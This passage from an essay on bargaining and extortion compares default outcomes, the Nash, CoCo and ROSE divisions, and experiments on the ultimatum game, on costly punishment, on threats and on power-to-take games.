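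The baseline can separate a refusal from extortion only if it depends on what the proposer offered. Suppose an even split of $10 is fair. A proposer who offers at least $5 could be entitled to the deal, while one who offers less is entitled only to the no-deal outcome. If the responder rejects $2, the proposer loses nothing he was entitled to, but if she rejects $8, he loses the $2 he would have kept. Wertheimer's test would imply this if people had a duty to accept fair offers.

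Such a duty would be too broad, though. A buyer who has lost interest in a used car can walk away from a fair price. It seems wrong, however, to want the car at that price and refuse it only to get more than a fair share. So the judgement also depends on why she refuses, which outsiders often can't see.

One answer to *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to culture. Its author reserves "threat" for consequences that the wider culture considers illegitimate. "Give me money or I'll hit you" is a threat, but "if you break into my house, I'll call the police" isn't. On this view, rejecting an unfair split is legitimate, but rejecting anything under $9 is a threat, because the responder is trying to get more than her fair share. The author admits it is very hard to say in general which consequences are legitimate, and suggests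 those that "make society a better place to live in".

A standard of fair shares isn't enough by itself either. The responder who threatens the proposer's savings asks for only $5, so she passes that test but fails most of the others. One has to judge both what she demands and what she will do to get it. The no-deal baseline addresses the second by distinguishing a refusal to share new gains from an attack on what someone already has.

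Other contributors to the LessWrong discussion wanted to drop or at least narrow the rule against threats. One pointed out that if "threat" covers every possible refusal, a responder can only make threats or surrender completely. That contributor thought that accepting low offers less often at least avoids spite. The questioner agreed that this was a reasonable strategy but asked why it wasn't still a threat. Another contributor agreed that it was and argued that threats can be good. If a proposer will offer $8 to someone who threatens to reject less, and $2 to everyone else, making the threat is the responder's best option.

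A third contributor thought the questioner had stretched both rules too far. The contributor said that the rules were meant for agents who can predict each other perfectly, and that nobody thinks you should withhold your wallet from an armed mugger. The questioner replied that the people in *Planecrash* follow the acceptance rule without being perfect predictors, and that governments apply "don't negotiate with terrorists" to ordinary humans. The questioner seems to be right on this point, because a proposer who is merely good at guessing which responders will refuse has the same reason as a perfect predictor to care whether a responder's refusal is extortion.

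Several contributors doubted that payoffs alone could distinguish a refusal from extortion. One said the problem comes down to finding a privileged default action, and knew of no solid formal solution. Another called an even split the obvious Schelling point, because the two players are in roughly symmetric positions and need each other's agreement to get anything.

There is also an argument from consistency. When two people split $10, $5 is the most that both can insist on and still make a deal. If both insist on $9, they never can. But this argument works only when the two sides are in similar positions and agree on what they are dividing. It wouldn't help the buyer and seller of a used car decide how to count the work the seller put into repairing it.

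*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests judging the practice instead of the individual act, by asking whether the practice makes the average agent better off. Its example is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist wouldn't otherwise help, so the law technically extorts help from him. But most people benefit from the law, which is why they consider it legitimate. On this view, whether refusing low offers is legitimate depends partly on whether it makes offers fairer, since otherwise it mostly destroys money.

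### Whose default counts

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* questions whether any default outcome deserves special treatment. Once someone has threatened you, the world in which they left you alone is no longer available, so it isn't clear why you should compare your options with it. One participant in the discussion said you might as well compare them with a world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster gives you $1,000. But without any default, a person who doesn't blow up your car has given you a generous gift. The essay's hypothesis is that "blackmail" is what it feels like when you sense that you shouldn't cooperate. If so, anyone following the rule "don't respond to blackmail" must rely mostly on an unexplained intuition to decide what counts as blackmail.

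A reader replied that the difference between the two imaginary worlds matters, because a convincing commitment to ignore blackmail might have made the blackmailer leave you alone, while no commitment of yours could have summoned the monster. This is a good reason to care about the default when choosing a policy, but it doesn't settle what the default is when the two sides describe it differently.

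Another reader defined the default as what the other person would do if they thought you didn't respond to incentives. By this definition, someone who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond is blackmailing you if they would have saved the child anyway, but offering a trade if they would have let the child drown. The reader saw that this rewards people for becoming callous, because their threats will then look like offers. A developer could exploit the same loophole by giving a bargaining agent a sincere dislike of every offer under $9. The agent's refusals wouldn't be attempts to influence anyone, so they wouldn't count as extortion. To detect extortion, one would have to examine the developer's reasons for building the agent that way.

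People often argue about the default because each side prefers a different one. Armstrong's example is the Cuban missile crisis. For the Americans, the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. For the Soviets, it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default was arguably nuclear war, and almost nothing could count as extortion compared with that.

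A dispute over pay can work the same way. If managers want to cut wages, the union can say decent pay is the default because it is long-standing company policy. The managers can answer that the default is a profitable company, and that wages should fall because the industry is declining. Negotiators also try to move the default while appearing helpful, for example by saying they are personally satisfied but can't control their army.

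Even the no-deal outcome can be a questionable default. Armstrong describes two people, one with water and one with food, who will both die if they don't trade. Neither would let that happen, so he asks whether "both die" can be the default. The default could instead be a trade just large enough to keep both alive, and they would bargain over the rest. If one then threatened not to trade, he would be threatening to push the other below the default.

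Armstrong concludes that choosing a default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. In the $10 game, when the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer thinks $4 is, the graded rule gives her $3.33 and him $5 on average. If both accepted $4 as the standard, she would get $4 and he would get $6, so both would be better off even if her standard was the right one.

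This doesn't settle which standard they should share, and each would still prefer the other to give way. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested assigning property rights so that people don't have to negotiate to correct a bad assignment. Someone else replied that we often can't tell in advance how those negotiations would end, which is one reason to have markets. In his later essay, Armstrong expects people with different standards to settle on a rough average, since anyone with an unusually demanding standard will lose deals.

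A default can also be widely shared and still unjust. In Nozick's example, the slave and his owner both expected the beatings. If shared expectations were enough to set the default, the owner's proposal to skip a beating would have been a genuine offer.

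## Divisions designed so that threats do not pay

Two players who agree on a default still have to divide whatever a deal would add to it. The best-known rules give a larger share to the player who has less to lose if the talks fail. A player can therefore gain by making failure worse for the other side, and a newer rule is meant to remove that advantage.

### From a default to a division

Economists call the payoffs in the no-deal outcome the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to get from there to a deal. If the players get *d*₁ and *d*₂ without a deal and *u*₁ and *u*₂ with one, they should choose the deal that makes

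(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

as large as possible. This is the Nash bargaining solution, and it maximises the product of the two players' gains.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four requirements. The players shouldn't settle for one deal when another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Changing the scale on which one of them measures payoffs shouldn't change the deal. Removing deals they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change it either. The last requirement is the most controversial, because a player's share can stay the same even after she loses all the options that favoured her and the leverage they gave her.

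Choosing the trade with the largest product of the two sides' gains doesn't require a common scale for those gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, and gains 12 on his own scale while Jack gains 5 on his. The product is 60, the largest of any possible trade. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double the product for every trade, so this one would still have the largest.

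When the players can pay each other and care only about money, a deal leaves each of them better off by the same number of dollars than without one. If the responder would get *r* and the proposer *q* without a deal, the responder's share of $10 is (10 + *r* − *q*)/2.

| What happens without a deal | Responder's share | Proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | $5 | $5 |
| The responder can get $4 elsewhere | $7 | $3 |
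| The proposer can get $4 elsewhere | $3 | $7 |
| The responder loses $4 | $3 | $7 |
| The responder gets $2 and the proposer gets $8 | $2 | $8 |

If the default is the split that an undemanding responder would have accepted, there is nothing left to divide, and the responder gets $2. When the two sides dispute the default, they are therefore disputing how much money each of them gets.

A $4 loss for the responder helps the proposer as much as a $4 outside option of his own. Nash's 1950 theory didn't cover deliberate harm of this kind, including Alice's button, because he considered only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without their consent.

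### Choosing the most useful threat

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to threats. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe his model in two stages. First, each player declares what they will do if the talks fail, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. The players then choose the best joint outcome and share the gain over that point.

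Suppose the threats would leave the players with *D*₁ and *D*₂, and the largest total they can earn together is *s*. Player 1 won't accept less than *D*₁, and can't get more than *s* − *D*₂ because player 2 won't accept less than *D*₂. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) takes the midpoint, which gives player 1

*s*/2 + (*D*₁ − *D*₂)/2.

Since *s* is fixed, player 1 wants *D*₁ − *D*₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants it as small as possible. Each will plan to lose a dollar if that would make the other lose more than a dollar.

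The players carry out these threats only if they fail to reach a deal, but the model assumes that they would then have to. This is a strong assumption about Alice, who has no reason to press her button once Bob has refused. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two players deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

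### The CoCo value

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) reach the same division by splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their original payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the highest payoff available in the first part plus the payoff the player can guarantee in the second.

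In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| Where they go | $3 vendor earns | $1 vendor earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the airport | $120 | $40 | $160 |
| $3 vendor at the airport, $1 vendor at the beach | $240 | $200 | $440 |
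| $3 vendor at the beach, $1 vendor at the airport | $600 | $80 | $680 |
| Both at the beach | $300 | $100 | $400 |

The largest total is $680, so the cooperative part gives each of them $340. In the competitive part both go to the beach, where the $3 vendor earns $200 more than her rival. Half of that difference, $100, is added to her share and subtracted from his, so her value is $440 and his is $240. They can achieve this if she takes the beach, he takes the airport and she pays him $160. Without a deal, both would go to the beach, where she would earn $300 and he would earn $100, so each gains $140 from the deal.

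This seems reasonable for hot dogs but alarming for Alice and Bob, who have $20,000 between them. If Alice presses her button, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing, so the competitive part puts her $9,500 ahead. Her CoCo value is $14,750 and Bob's is $5,250. The formula gives her $4,750, although she had asked for only $1,000.

In general, a threat that would cost Alice *c* and Bob *h* earns her (*h* − *c*)/2 if *h* is larger than *c*, so each extra dollar of harm she could do is worth 50 cents to her. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an essay by Diffractor, points out that people who bargained this way would have a reason to keep inventing worse ways to hurt each other, just to use in negotiations.

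Kohlberg and Neyman use the formula, extended to many players, to estimate what a position is worth to someone willing to abuse it, but they don't present such payments as fair. In one example, a large group of people can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, which makes the regulator's position worth a quarter of their output. If the expected punishment for a groundless refusal is half the output lost, the position is worth only about 6% of the output. Lawmakers can use these estimates to see where extortion is tempting, without concluding that anyone should pay.

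### The property that rewards threats

Kalai and Kalai proved that CoCo is the only rule that has all five of a particular set of properties. One is that the players leave no money unclaimed, and another is that gaining an option never reduces a player's own share. According to Diffractor, CoCo rewards threats because of the property about extra options.

Suppose Alice's button has jammed, and Bob will lose everything unless they reach an arrangement. Bob would gladly pay for a way out, even if Alice got half of what he saved. If extra options can't reduce her share, she must get at least as much when the button works and she could leave it alone. Diffractor thinks this last step is the mistake, because Bob's willingness to pay Alice when she has no choice doesn't give him a reason to pay her when she does. Chicken is another counterexample to the assumption that extra options can't reduce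 a player's share. A driver whose car has no steering wheel gets her way, but if she had one, the other driver could demand that she sometimes swerve.

Kalai and Kalai defend the property from an arbiter's point of view. If having extra options could reduce a player's share, players would hide some of their options, and the arbiter might miss the outcome with the largest total payoff.

Diffractor first tried keeping the equal split of gains but changing the disagreement point. Each player's fallback would have to be a best response to the other's, so nobody could choose one merely to hurt the other. Alice would then get nothing for her button, since pressing it only costs her $500. The vendors would still get $440 and $240, because going to the beach is the best plan for both if they can't agree. But many games have several such pairs of fallbacks. In Chicken, either driver could go straight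 while the other swerves, and each would prefer to be the one going straight.

A commenter also questioned the idea that extreme threats are empty. A driver who chooses her policy in advance might do best by planning to go straight if bargaining fails, because that plan gets her better terms. The same reasoning supports a policy of rejecting low offers, so anyone who accepts it for the responder needs some other reason to reject it for the driver.

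### How the ROSE value works

Diffractor's second proposal, published in 2022, is the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It averages the outcomes of two imaginary games, one for each order of play.

Suppose Alice moves first, knowing that Bob will respond in whatever way is best for him. She can pay him to choose the response that makes their total largest instead, and she only has to leave him a cent better off than his own best response would. She keeps the rest of the total, so she chooses the move that leaves her the most. Bob can then suggest the outcome with the largest total across all of their possible moves, guarantee Alice the amount she would have kept, and keep whatever remains.

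If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the most that each player could extract by going first, player 1's ROSE value is

*s*/2 + (*E*₁ − *E*₂)/2.

This has the same form as the CoCo value, but the players compete to extract surplus rather than to end up further ahead.

In the hot-dog game, if the $3 vendor goes first, she takes the beach. Her rival's best response would be to join her and earn $100, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport, where he earns $80. She keeps $580. If he goes first, he takes the beach, and her best response would be to join him and earn $300. She would earn only $240 at the airport, so he pays her $60 to go there and keeps $140. She then suggests the $680 arrangement, guarantees him his $140 and keeps $540. Averaging the two games gives her $560 and him $120.

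She therefore pays him $40 under ROSE, compared with $160 under CoCo. By moving to the airport he gives up $20 of his own earnings and saves her $300. After covering that $20, he gains $140 under CoCo but only $20 under ROSE. It isn't obvious that the ROSE division is fairer, since they can't reach $680 without his cooperation.

Diffractor also gets these figures from Yudkowsky's approach to disagreements about fairness. Each vendor thinks the fair result is the one they get by going first, so she thinks he should get $100 and he thinks she should get $540. If each stops the other from getting more than that, $40 of the $680 is left over, and they split it.

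ROSE gives Alice nothing extra for having the button. If she goes first and doesn't press it, the total is $20,000 and Bob's best payoff is $10,000, so she extracts the other $10,000. If she presses it, Bob gets nothing, but the total is only $9,500, so she extracts $9,500. Bob also extracts $10,000 when he goes first, so both keep what they have.

Diffractor proved a general version of this. Suppose each player gets buttons that destroy any amount of the other players' payoffs, up to some limit, without reducing their own. The ROSE values stay the same, however high the limits are. Pressing a button lowers the total and the victim's best payoff by the same amount, so the player who presses it can't extract more than before.

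A player who really wants to do the harmful thing still gets paid not to do it. If pressing the button were worth $500 to Alice, Bob would pay her $500 to leave it alone. She would be like the neighbour who loves loud music and will turn it down for a price.

### Threats with a condition attached

The buttons in Diffractor's theorem do the same damage whatever the other player does. Diffractor found that a player can still gain from a threat that damages only some of the other player's options. For example, Alice might set her button to go off unless Bob sends her $1,000. If she goes first, his best response is to pay. If he goes first, he sends nothing, and she has no reason to press the button. She gains $1,000 in one game and nothing in the other, so ROSE gives her $500.

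Diffractor considers this a big improvement on CoCo, because the reward depends on what the threat obtains rather than on how much damage it could do. But the damage limits how much Alice can demand, so she would still benefit from a more destructive button. If she rigs the button to go off unless Bob sends her all $10,000, she gains $5,000 on average, which is more than CoCo gives her.

One reader asked whether people should want a rule that ignores conditional threats. Someone who defends their gold makes only the option of stealing it worse for a burglar, and a burglar who ignored such threats would try to steal it anyway.

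In the comments on the 2022 proposal, Diffractor announced a possible replacement, found that it had the same problem, and then reported another that provably avoids it but needed much more work. Diffractor has apparently not published the second rule. Others have extended the older approach. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends values like CoCo, which include threat power, to games with many players and stages. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) uses a similar decomposition to derive Nash's original solution.

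### The baker's bread

Another reader objected that ROSE is unfair to honest traders. In the reader's example, a baker has already made some bread and can either give it to a customer or bin it. He gains nothing by binning it, so the customer has to pay him only one cent. The reader asked how the baker could make a profit.

ROSE treats the baker like Alice, because both can make someone else worse off without gaining anything themselves. Bob already had his money, while the customer never had the bread, but neither ROSE nor CoCo takes this difference into account. CoCo therefore rewards both the baker and Alice. The table assumes that the bread is worth $4 to the customer.

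| Position | Gain under CoCo | Gain under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| Alice can press her button | $4,750 | Nothing |
| Alice can rig it to demand $1,000 | $4,750 | $500 |
| Alice can rig it to demand $10,000 | $4,750 | $5,000 |
| The baker can bin the bread | $2 | One cent |

The reader who raised the objection also suggested an answer. Before baking, the baker can phone the customer and tell her that the ingredients will cost him $1. If she knows she will want the bread and values it at $1.01 or more, she should commit to paying $1.01. If there is a 50% chance that she will want it, she could promise to pay $1.01 either way, or $2.02 only if she wants it. The calculation gets more complicated if she is also unsure how much she will want it.

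Agreeing before the costs are sunk protects the baker from a loss, but he still makes only a cent of profit. To earn a living, he would have to count his own time as a cost. Agreeing early also requires finding the customer in advance, which a shop selling to passers-by can't do.

The responder in the ultimatum game is in a similar position. If she had to choose "yes" or "no" without regard to the offer, ROSE would give her nothing, because refusing only destroys the proposer's money. But she sees the offer before she answers, so her answer can depend on it. If she commits first, she can refuse anything less than the full $10, and the proposer can do no better than offer it. If he commits first, he offers nothing, and she can do no better than accept. Averaging the two cases gives her $5.

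However, her policy is a conditional threat with the same structure as Alice's rigged button. A rule that made all such threats worthless might also leave the responder with nothing, unless it accounted for what each side started with.

### Several answers at once

When the players can't pay each other, ROSE can give more than one solution. Diffractor suggests that they use the same method to bargain over which one to choose, and repeat this until the remaining differences are tiny, but hasn't proved that this works. One commenter worried that a stubborn player could still threaten to wreck everything over a tiny difference, and another thought that the same solutions might survive every round.

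All the solutions share a minimum standard. Each player must do at least as well on average as if they had tossed a coin and let the winner choose any outcome the loser would not walk away from. In the $10 game, the coin toss is worth an average of $5 to each player, so only an even split meets the standard.

Making the no-deal outcome worse doesn't change these solutions unless it lets someone ask for more than they could before. Suppose refusing costs the responder $4 on top of the lost deal, and the players can divide only the $10. Nash's solution cuts her share from $5 to $3, while ROSE leaves it at $5.

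### A fair share that the other side can dispute

These rules give an agent one possible standard for its fair share. If refusing leaves both sides with nothing, the Nash, CoCo and ROSE calculations all give the responder $5, so she has good grounds for regarding $2 as unfair. But the calculations give the proposer no reason to accept her standard. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out that safe Pareto improvements avoid this problem.

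The proposer may have a principled rule of his own. If refusing costs the responder $4, a proposer who follows Nash can offer $3 in good faith to a responder who follows ROSE and expects $5. Each can point to reasonable properties that their rule satisfies, and each can decide to insist on it whatever the other does.

If she responds with probabilistic refusal, she turns down his $3 offer about two times in seven, so he gains nothing by insisting on Nash's division. Because each refusal also costs her $4, she expects about $1 instead of the $3 she would get by accepting.

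## What experiments show about people who reject low offers

Bargaining theory can suggest what share a responder should claim, but it takes evidence to learn how proposers react when she holds out for it. Economists have studied this with real money since Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum game. They now know fairly well how people behave, but much less about their reasons.

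### What people offer and refuse

In the first experiment, 21 pairs divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that seven proposers offered an even split and that the average offer was 37% of the sum. When the players returned a week later, only two proposers offered an even split, the average offer was 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. Backward induction predicts offers close to zero and no refusals.

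Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. That refusal rate is a poor guide to how people respond to a $2 offer, because it covers all offers and most were much higher than $2. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, but acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20%.

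Given these refusal rates, a proposer who wants only money does best by offering between 40% and 50%. Generous offers are therefore weak evidence that proposers care about fairness, since many proposers may only fear a refusal.

People's idea of a fair offer also depends on how the proposer got the role. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bid for the two roles at auction. Proposers paid about twice as much as responders and offered them about a third of the money being divided. In another experiment, the players with better quiz scores became proposers, and even splits again became less common. An offer of $3.30 out of $10 that would seem mean from a proposer chosen by luck apparently seems reasonable from one who paid for the role.

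### Large sums and different societies

The sums in most of these experiments are small, with a median of $10 in the pooled data. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that larger sums made proposers only slightly less generous. The sums ranged from a tiny fraction of a country's annual income per head to almost 18% of it, and the share offered fell by less than six percentage points across that range. Responders refused less often when the sums were larger.

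Proposers rarely make very low offers, so experimenters had seen few responders turn down a small share of a large sum. List, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, used much larger sums than earlier experiments and a design that produced many low offers. As the sum grew, responders refused the same percentage offer less often, and the refusal rate approached zero.

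This is a problem for the CORE Econ model of a taste for rejecting unfair offers, because the lowest offer a responder accepts there is a fixed fraction of the sum, *R*/(2(1 + *R*)). Under this model, someone who refuses $2 out of $10 would also refuse $200,000 out of $1 million. People don't behave this way, so the satisfaction of refusing must grow more slowly than the money. The graded acceptance rule has the same problem, because a responder who follows it rejects these two offers equally often.

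Societies differ, but it is hard to say how much. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite an average offer of 26% among 21 participants in Peru who were dividing $160, and 51% among 11 participants in Japan who were dividing $50. Both groups are very small, and most studies sample only one city per country. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. In the pooled data, responders' behaviour differed between regions but proposers' did not. With one exception, standard measures of national culture did not explain the differences.

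CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that responders in experiments in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half. A responder who turned down $7 out of $10 was not punishing a stingy proposer. The responders may have disliked inequality even when it favoured them, or they may not have wanted to owe someone for a gift that would be hard to return.

### Why responders refuse

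Responders judge what the proposer meant by an offer as well as how much each player would get. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) varied what else the proposer could have offered. Responders rejected the same offer less often when the proposer could not have offered more. Dislike of unequal outcomes is the simplest explanation for why someone would rather both players got nothing than accept $2 while the proposer keeps $8, but it can't explain why rejection rates for identical offers changed with the alternatives.

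Responders may also refuse low offers to teach proposers a lesson. *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 2002) examined this with 192 participants in Jerusalem and Bonn. The proposer could split 10 evenly or keep 8 and offer 2, and the responder could refuse only the uneven split. Everyone played eight rounds, each with a different partner. In half of the sessions, the proposer saw the responder's answer immediately. In the others, he learned only his total earnings, after the last round.

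Responders often refused the uneven split even when the proposer wouldn't find out until it was too late to change his offers. When he could see their answers, they refused more often at first, but by the end the rate had dropped to the level seen when answers were hidden. This suggests that some early refusals were meant to improve later offers. A responder never met the same proposer again, but a proposer who had learned to expect refusals might treat the next responder better. That benefit disappears as the last round approaches. If responders had simply enjoyed letting proposers know they were being punished, the difference between the two versions should have lasted.

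The hidden refusals still cost proposers money, so they could have come from a desire for revenge. The impunity game rules this out because the proposer keeps his $8 either way. Responders often refuse unfair offers in this game too, even in private versions where the proposer never learns of the refusal. Anger or self-respect might explain such refusals, but neither punishment nor a dislike of inequality can, because refusing takes nothing from the proposer and widens the gap between the players.

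According to the theory of strong reciprocity, people refuse unfair offers because they have a general preference for fairness, so the people who pay to punish unfair treatment are also the people who repay kindness. Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012). Participants played the ultimatum game and three others that measure generosity, trustworthiness and cooperation. Those who refused unfair offers were no more likely than anyone else to behave well in the other games. Their answers to questions afterwards suggested that they refused in order to avoid accepting an inferior status.

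A small study also suggests this. In it, 16 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger refused unfair offers about as often as 28 other people did. With so few donors, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results also concern only motives, and a person who refuses out of wounded pride may still cause a proposer to make better offers to others.

Some refusals may even come from spite, a wish to make other people worse off whether or not they have done anything wrong. Spite is hard to detect in the ultimatum game because a spiteful responder and an indignant one would both refuse $2. The evidence is clearer when people harm those who haven't wronged them. In an experiment with a "vendetta game", in which players can take each other's assets at a cost, people took more when an unfair procedure had produced the inequality between them. Even those the procedure had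 favoured did so.

### Paying to punish people who don't contribute

The best-known evidence that punishment works comes from public-goods games. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) uses a version in which four players have 20 tokens each. Every token put into a common project pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps all his tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, he ends up with 44 and they end up with 24 each.

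The players then see what everyone contributed and can pay one token to take three from someone else. Keeping everything earns a player 12 tokens more than contributing, so the others can cancel that advantage by spending four tokens between them. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups each round so that no two players met twice, so a punisher couldn't benefit from the target's later behaviour. Many people punished anyway. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell when they couldn't.

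*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from a similar game played in 16 cities. In some cities, players punished people who had contributed more than them almost as heavily as people who had contributed less. The option to punish helped cooperation much less in those cities. Revenge may explain some of the punishment of high contributors, because groups stayed together and low contributors could retaliate for earlier punishment.

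People who punish may end up poorer, even when punishment raises cooperation. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak (2008) added a costly punishment option to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation increased but average earnings did not, and the players who earned the most tended not to punish. They usually responded to defection by defecting. Punishment might not explain the whole difference in earnings, because players who often meet uncooperative partners have more occasions to punish and would earn less anyway.

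The lesson of this for a responder is unclear, because the successful players could respond more mildly by ceasing to cooperate. In the ultimatum game, a responder can do that only by refusing the offer, which costs both sides money. A responder with an outside option is closer to the successful players' position, because she can take her business elsewhere.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

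A policy of refusing low offers is supposed to deter proposers from making them, but players in these games punish only after the fact. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, studied what happens when a responder can announce her intentions but nothing forces her to follow through. Their 294 participants divided $20. The proposer could choose a split that favoured the responder ("share") or take $10 more for himself ("grab"). If he grabbed, she could accept what was left or refuse and leave both with nothing.

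In half of the sessions, the responder could first write the proposer a message. This raised the proportion of proposers who shared from 41% to 58%. More than half of the messages contained a threat to refuse. In the simplest form of the game, proposers shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. When proposers grabbed, responders refused 43% of the time if they had threatened to and 18% of the time if they hadn't.

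Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this with a theory of anger. People become angry when they get less than they expected, and someone who makes a threat expects it to work. If the proposer ignores the threat, the responder is more disappointed than if she had said nothing, and so more willing to give up money to hurt him. On this account, making a threat helps to make it credible. Another possible explanation is that responders threaten mostly when they already feel inclined to refuse. The same person refuses more often after making a threat than after making none, which counts against the increase being only a difference between tough and soft people, but that person could still feel tougher in some rounds than in others.

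We can also use the experiment to check whether responders refused often enough to make low offers unprofitable for proposers. The table covers the simplest form of the game, in the sessions with messages. Each pair of amounts lists the proposer's money first.

| Share | Grab | Grabbing stops paying if refusals exceed | Actual refusals after a grab | Proposers who shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 and $11 | $19 and $1 | 53% | 50% | 85% |
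| $8 and $12 | $18 and $2 | 56% | 50% | 75% |
| $7 and $13 | $17 and $3 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| $6 and $14 | $16 and $4 | 63% | 24% | 35% |
| $5 and $15 | $15 and $5 | 67% | 20% | 25% |

On these figures, grabbing paid on average in every version, though only just in the first two. Many proposers shared anyway. Some may have wanted to be fair or to avoid a gamble, but proposers also expected many refusals. After reading the messages, they estimated a 60% chance of refusal on average, while those who grabbed were refused only 28% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because proposers who had received a frightening message were less likely to grab.

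Pairs also lost the whole $20 less often with messages, in about 13% of games rather than 18%, which saved an average of $1.05 per pair. Messages raised responders' average earnings and lowered proposers'. However, every "share" option gave the responder more than half of the money. In the version where grabbing left her with $5, she was threatening in order to get $15. The experiment shows that threats can work, but it isn't evidence about enforcing an even split.

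### Minimums that proposers can see

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) removed the doubt about whether the responder would keep her word. Their 288 participants in Jena divided €12 over 16 rounds, each time with a new partner. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder chose the lowest offer she would accept without the proposer seeing it. In the second version, he saw her minimum before making his offer, and the rules barred her from accepting less. In the third, both players could commit at the same time.

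Responders who care only about money should use a visible minimum to demand €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 he would get anyway. No responder in the experiment did this. The average visible minimum was about €6.45, and the most common was €6. In the ordinary version, the average minimum was roughly €4 by the last rounds.

By the last rounds, responders whose minimums were visible earned at least €2.30 more than those whose minimums were hidden, while proposers earned about the same in both versions. Responders could gain without proposers losing because almost every negotiation succeeded when minimums were visible. When minimums were hidden, agreement was more than 20 percentage points less likely, and players kept losing money to refusals until the end.

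This is good evidence that a policy of refusing low offers helps mainly when proposers know about it in advance. In the ordinary version, proposers learned the responder's minimum only after each round, and they never met her again. Proposers' demands rose slightly as the experiment went on, while responders' minimums fell. In the earlier calculation of when a refusal earns back the money it gives up, *g* (the increase in later offers) seems to be small when people bargain with a series of strangers. A responder who can show the proposer her minimum gets the better offer immediately and usually doesn't need to refuse.

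The €6 commitments are also evidence of how people choose a fair share. Nash's solution would give the proposer €7 and the responder €5, because the proposer can count on €2 without a deal. Most responders ignored this advantage and asked for half of the total. When both players could commit, some made incompatible demands in the early rounds, like Schelling's letter-writers, but they soon settled on nearly equal demands. However, they had an obvious number to settle on, which the buyer and seller of a used car usually lack.

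### Taking what someone has earned

In the power-to-take game, one player can take money that belongs to the other. This makes it closer to the case of Alice and Bob than the ultimatum game, where the responder loses nothing she already had. *Deterring Exploitation* (Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira, 2024) reports a power-to-take experiment with 328 students in Osaka, who each first earned 1,000 yen by counting digits. The proposer then chose what fraction of the responder's money to take. The responder could then destroy any fraction of her 1,000 yen, including the part he was taking.

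If he takes 60%, for example, he would have 1,600 yen and she would have 400. If she destroys everything she earned, she loses 400 yen and he loses 600, the same proportions as when a responder refuses $4 out of $10.

Drouvelis and colleagues varied the game in two ways. In some versions, the responder could instead destroy the proposer's own 1,000 yen at no cost to herself. In some, the proposer could give money to the responder rather than take it from her.

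| Free retaliation | Proposer can give | Average taken, minus gifts | Responders who destroyed anything | Proposer's average earnings | Responder's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 54% | 6 of 43 | 1,449 yen | 458 yen |
| No | Yes | 61% | 15 of 40 | 1,388 yen | 375 yen |
| Yes | No | 59% | 30 of 41 | 951 yen | 406 yen |
| Yes | Yes | 36% | 28 of 40 | 954 yen | 630 yen |

When retaliation was expensive, most responders accepted losing more than half of what they had earned. They retaliated far more often when it was free, but this alone didn't stop proposers from taking money. Proposers took significantly less only when retaliation was free and they also had the option to give. Even then, those who took anything took as much as in the other versions. The average amount taken fell because 12 of the 40 proposers gave money instead and some others took nothing.

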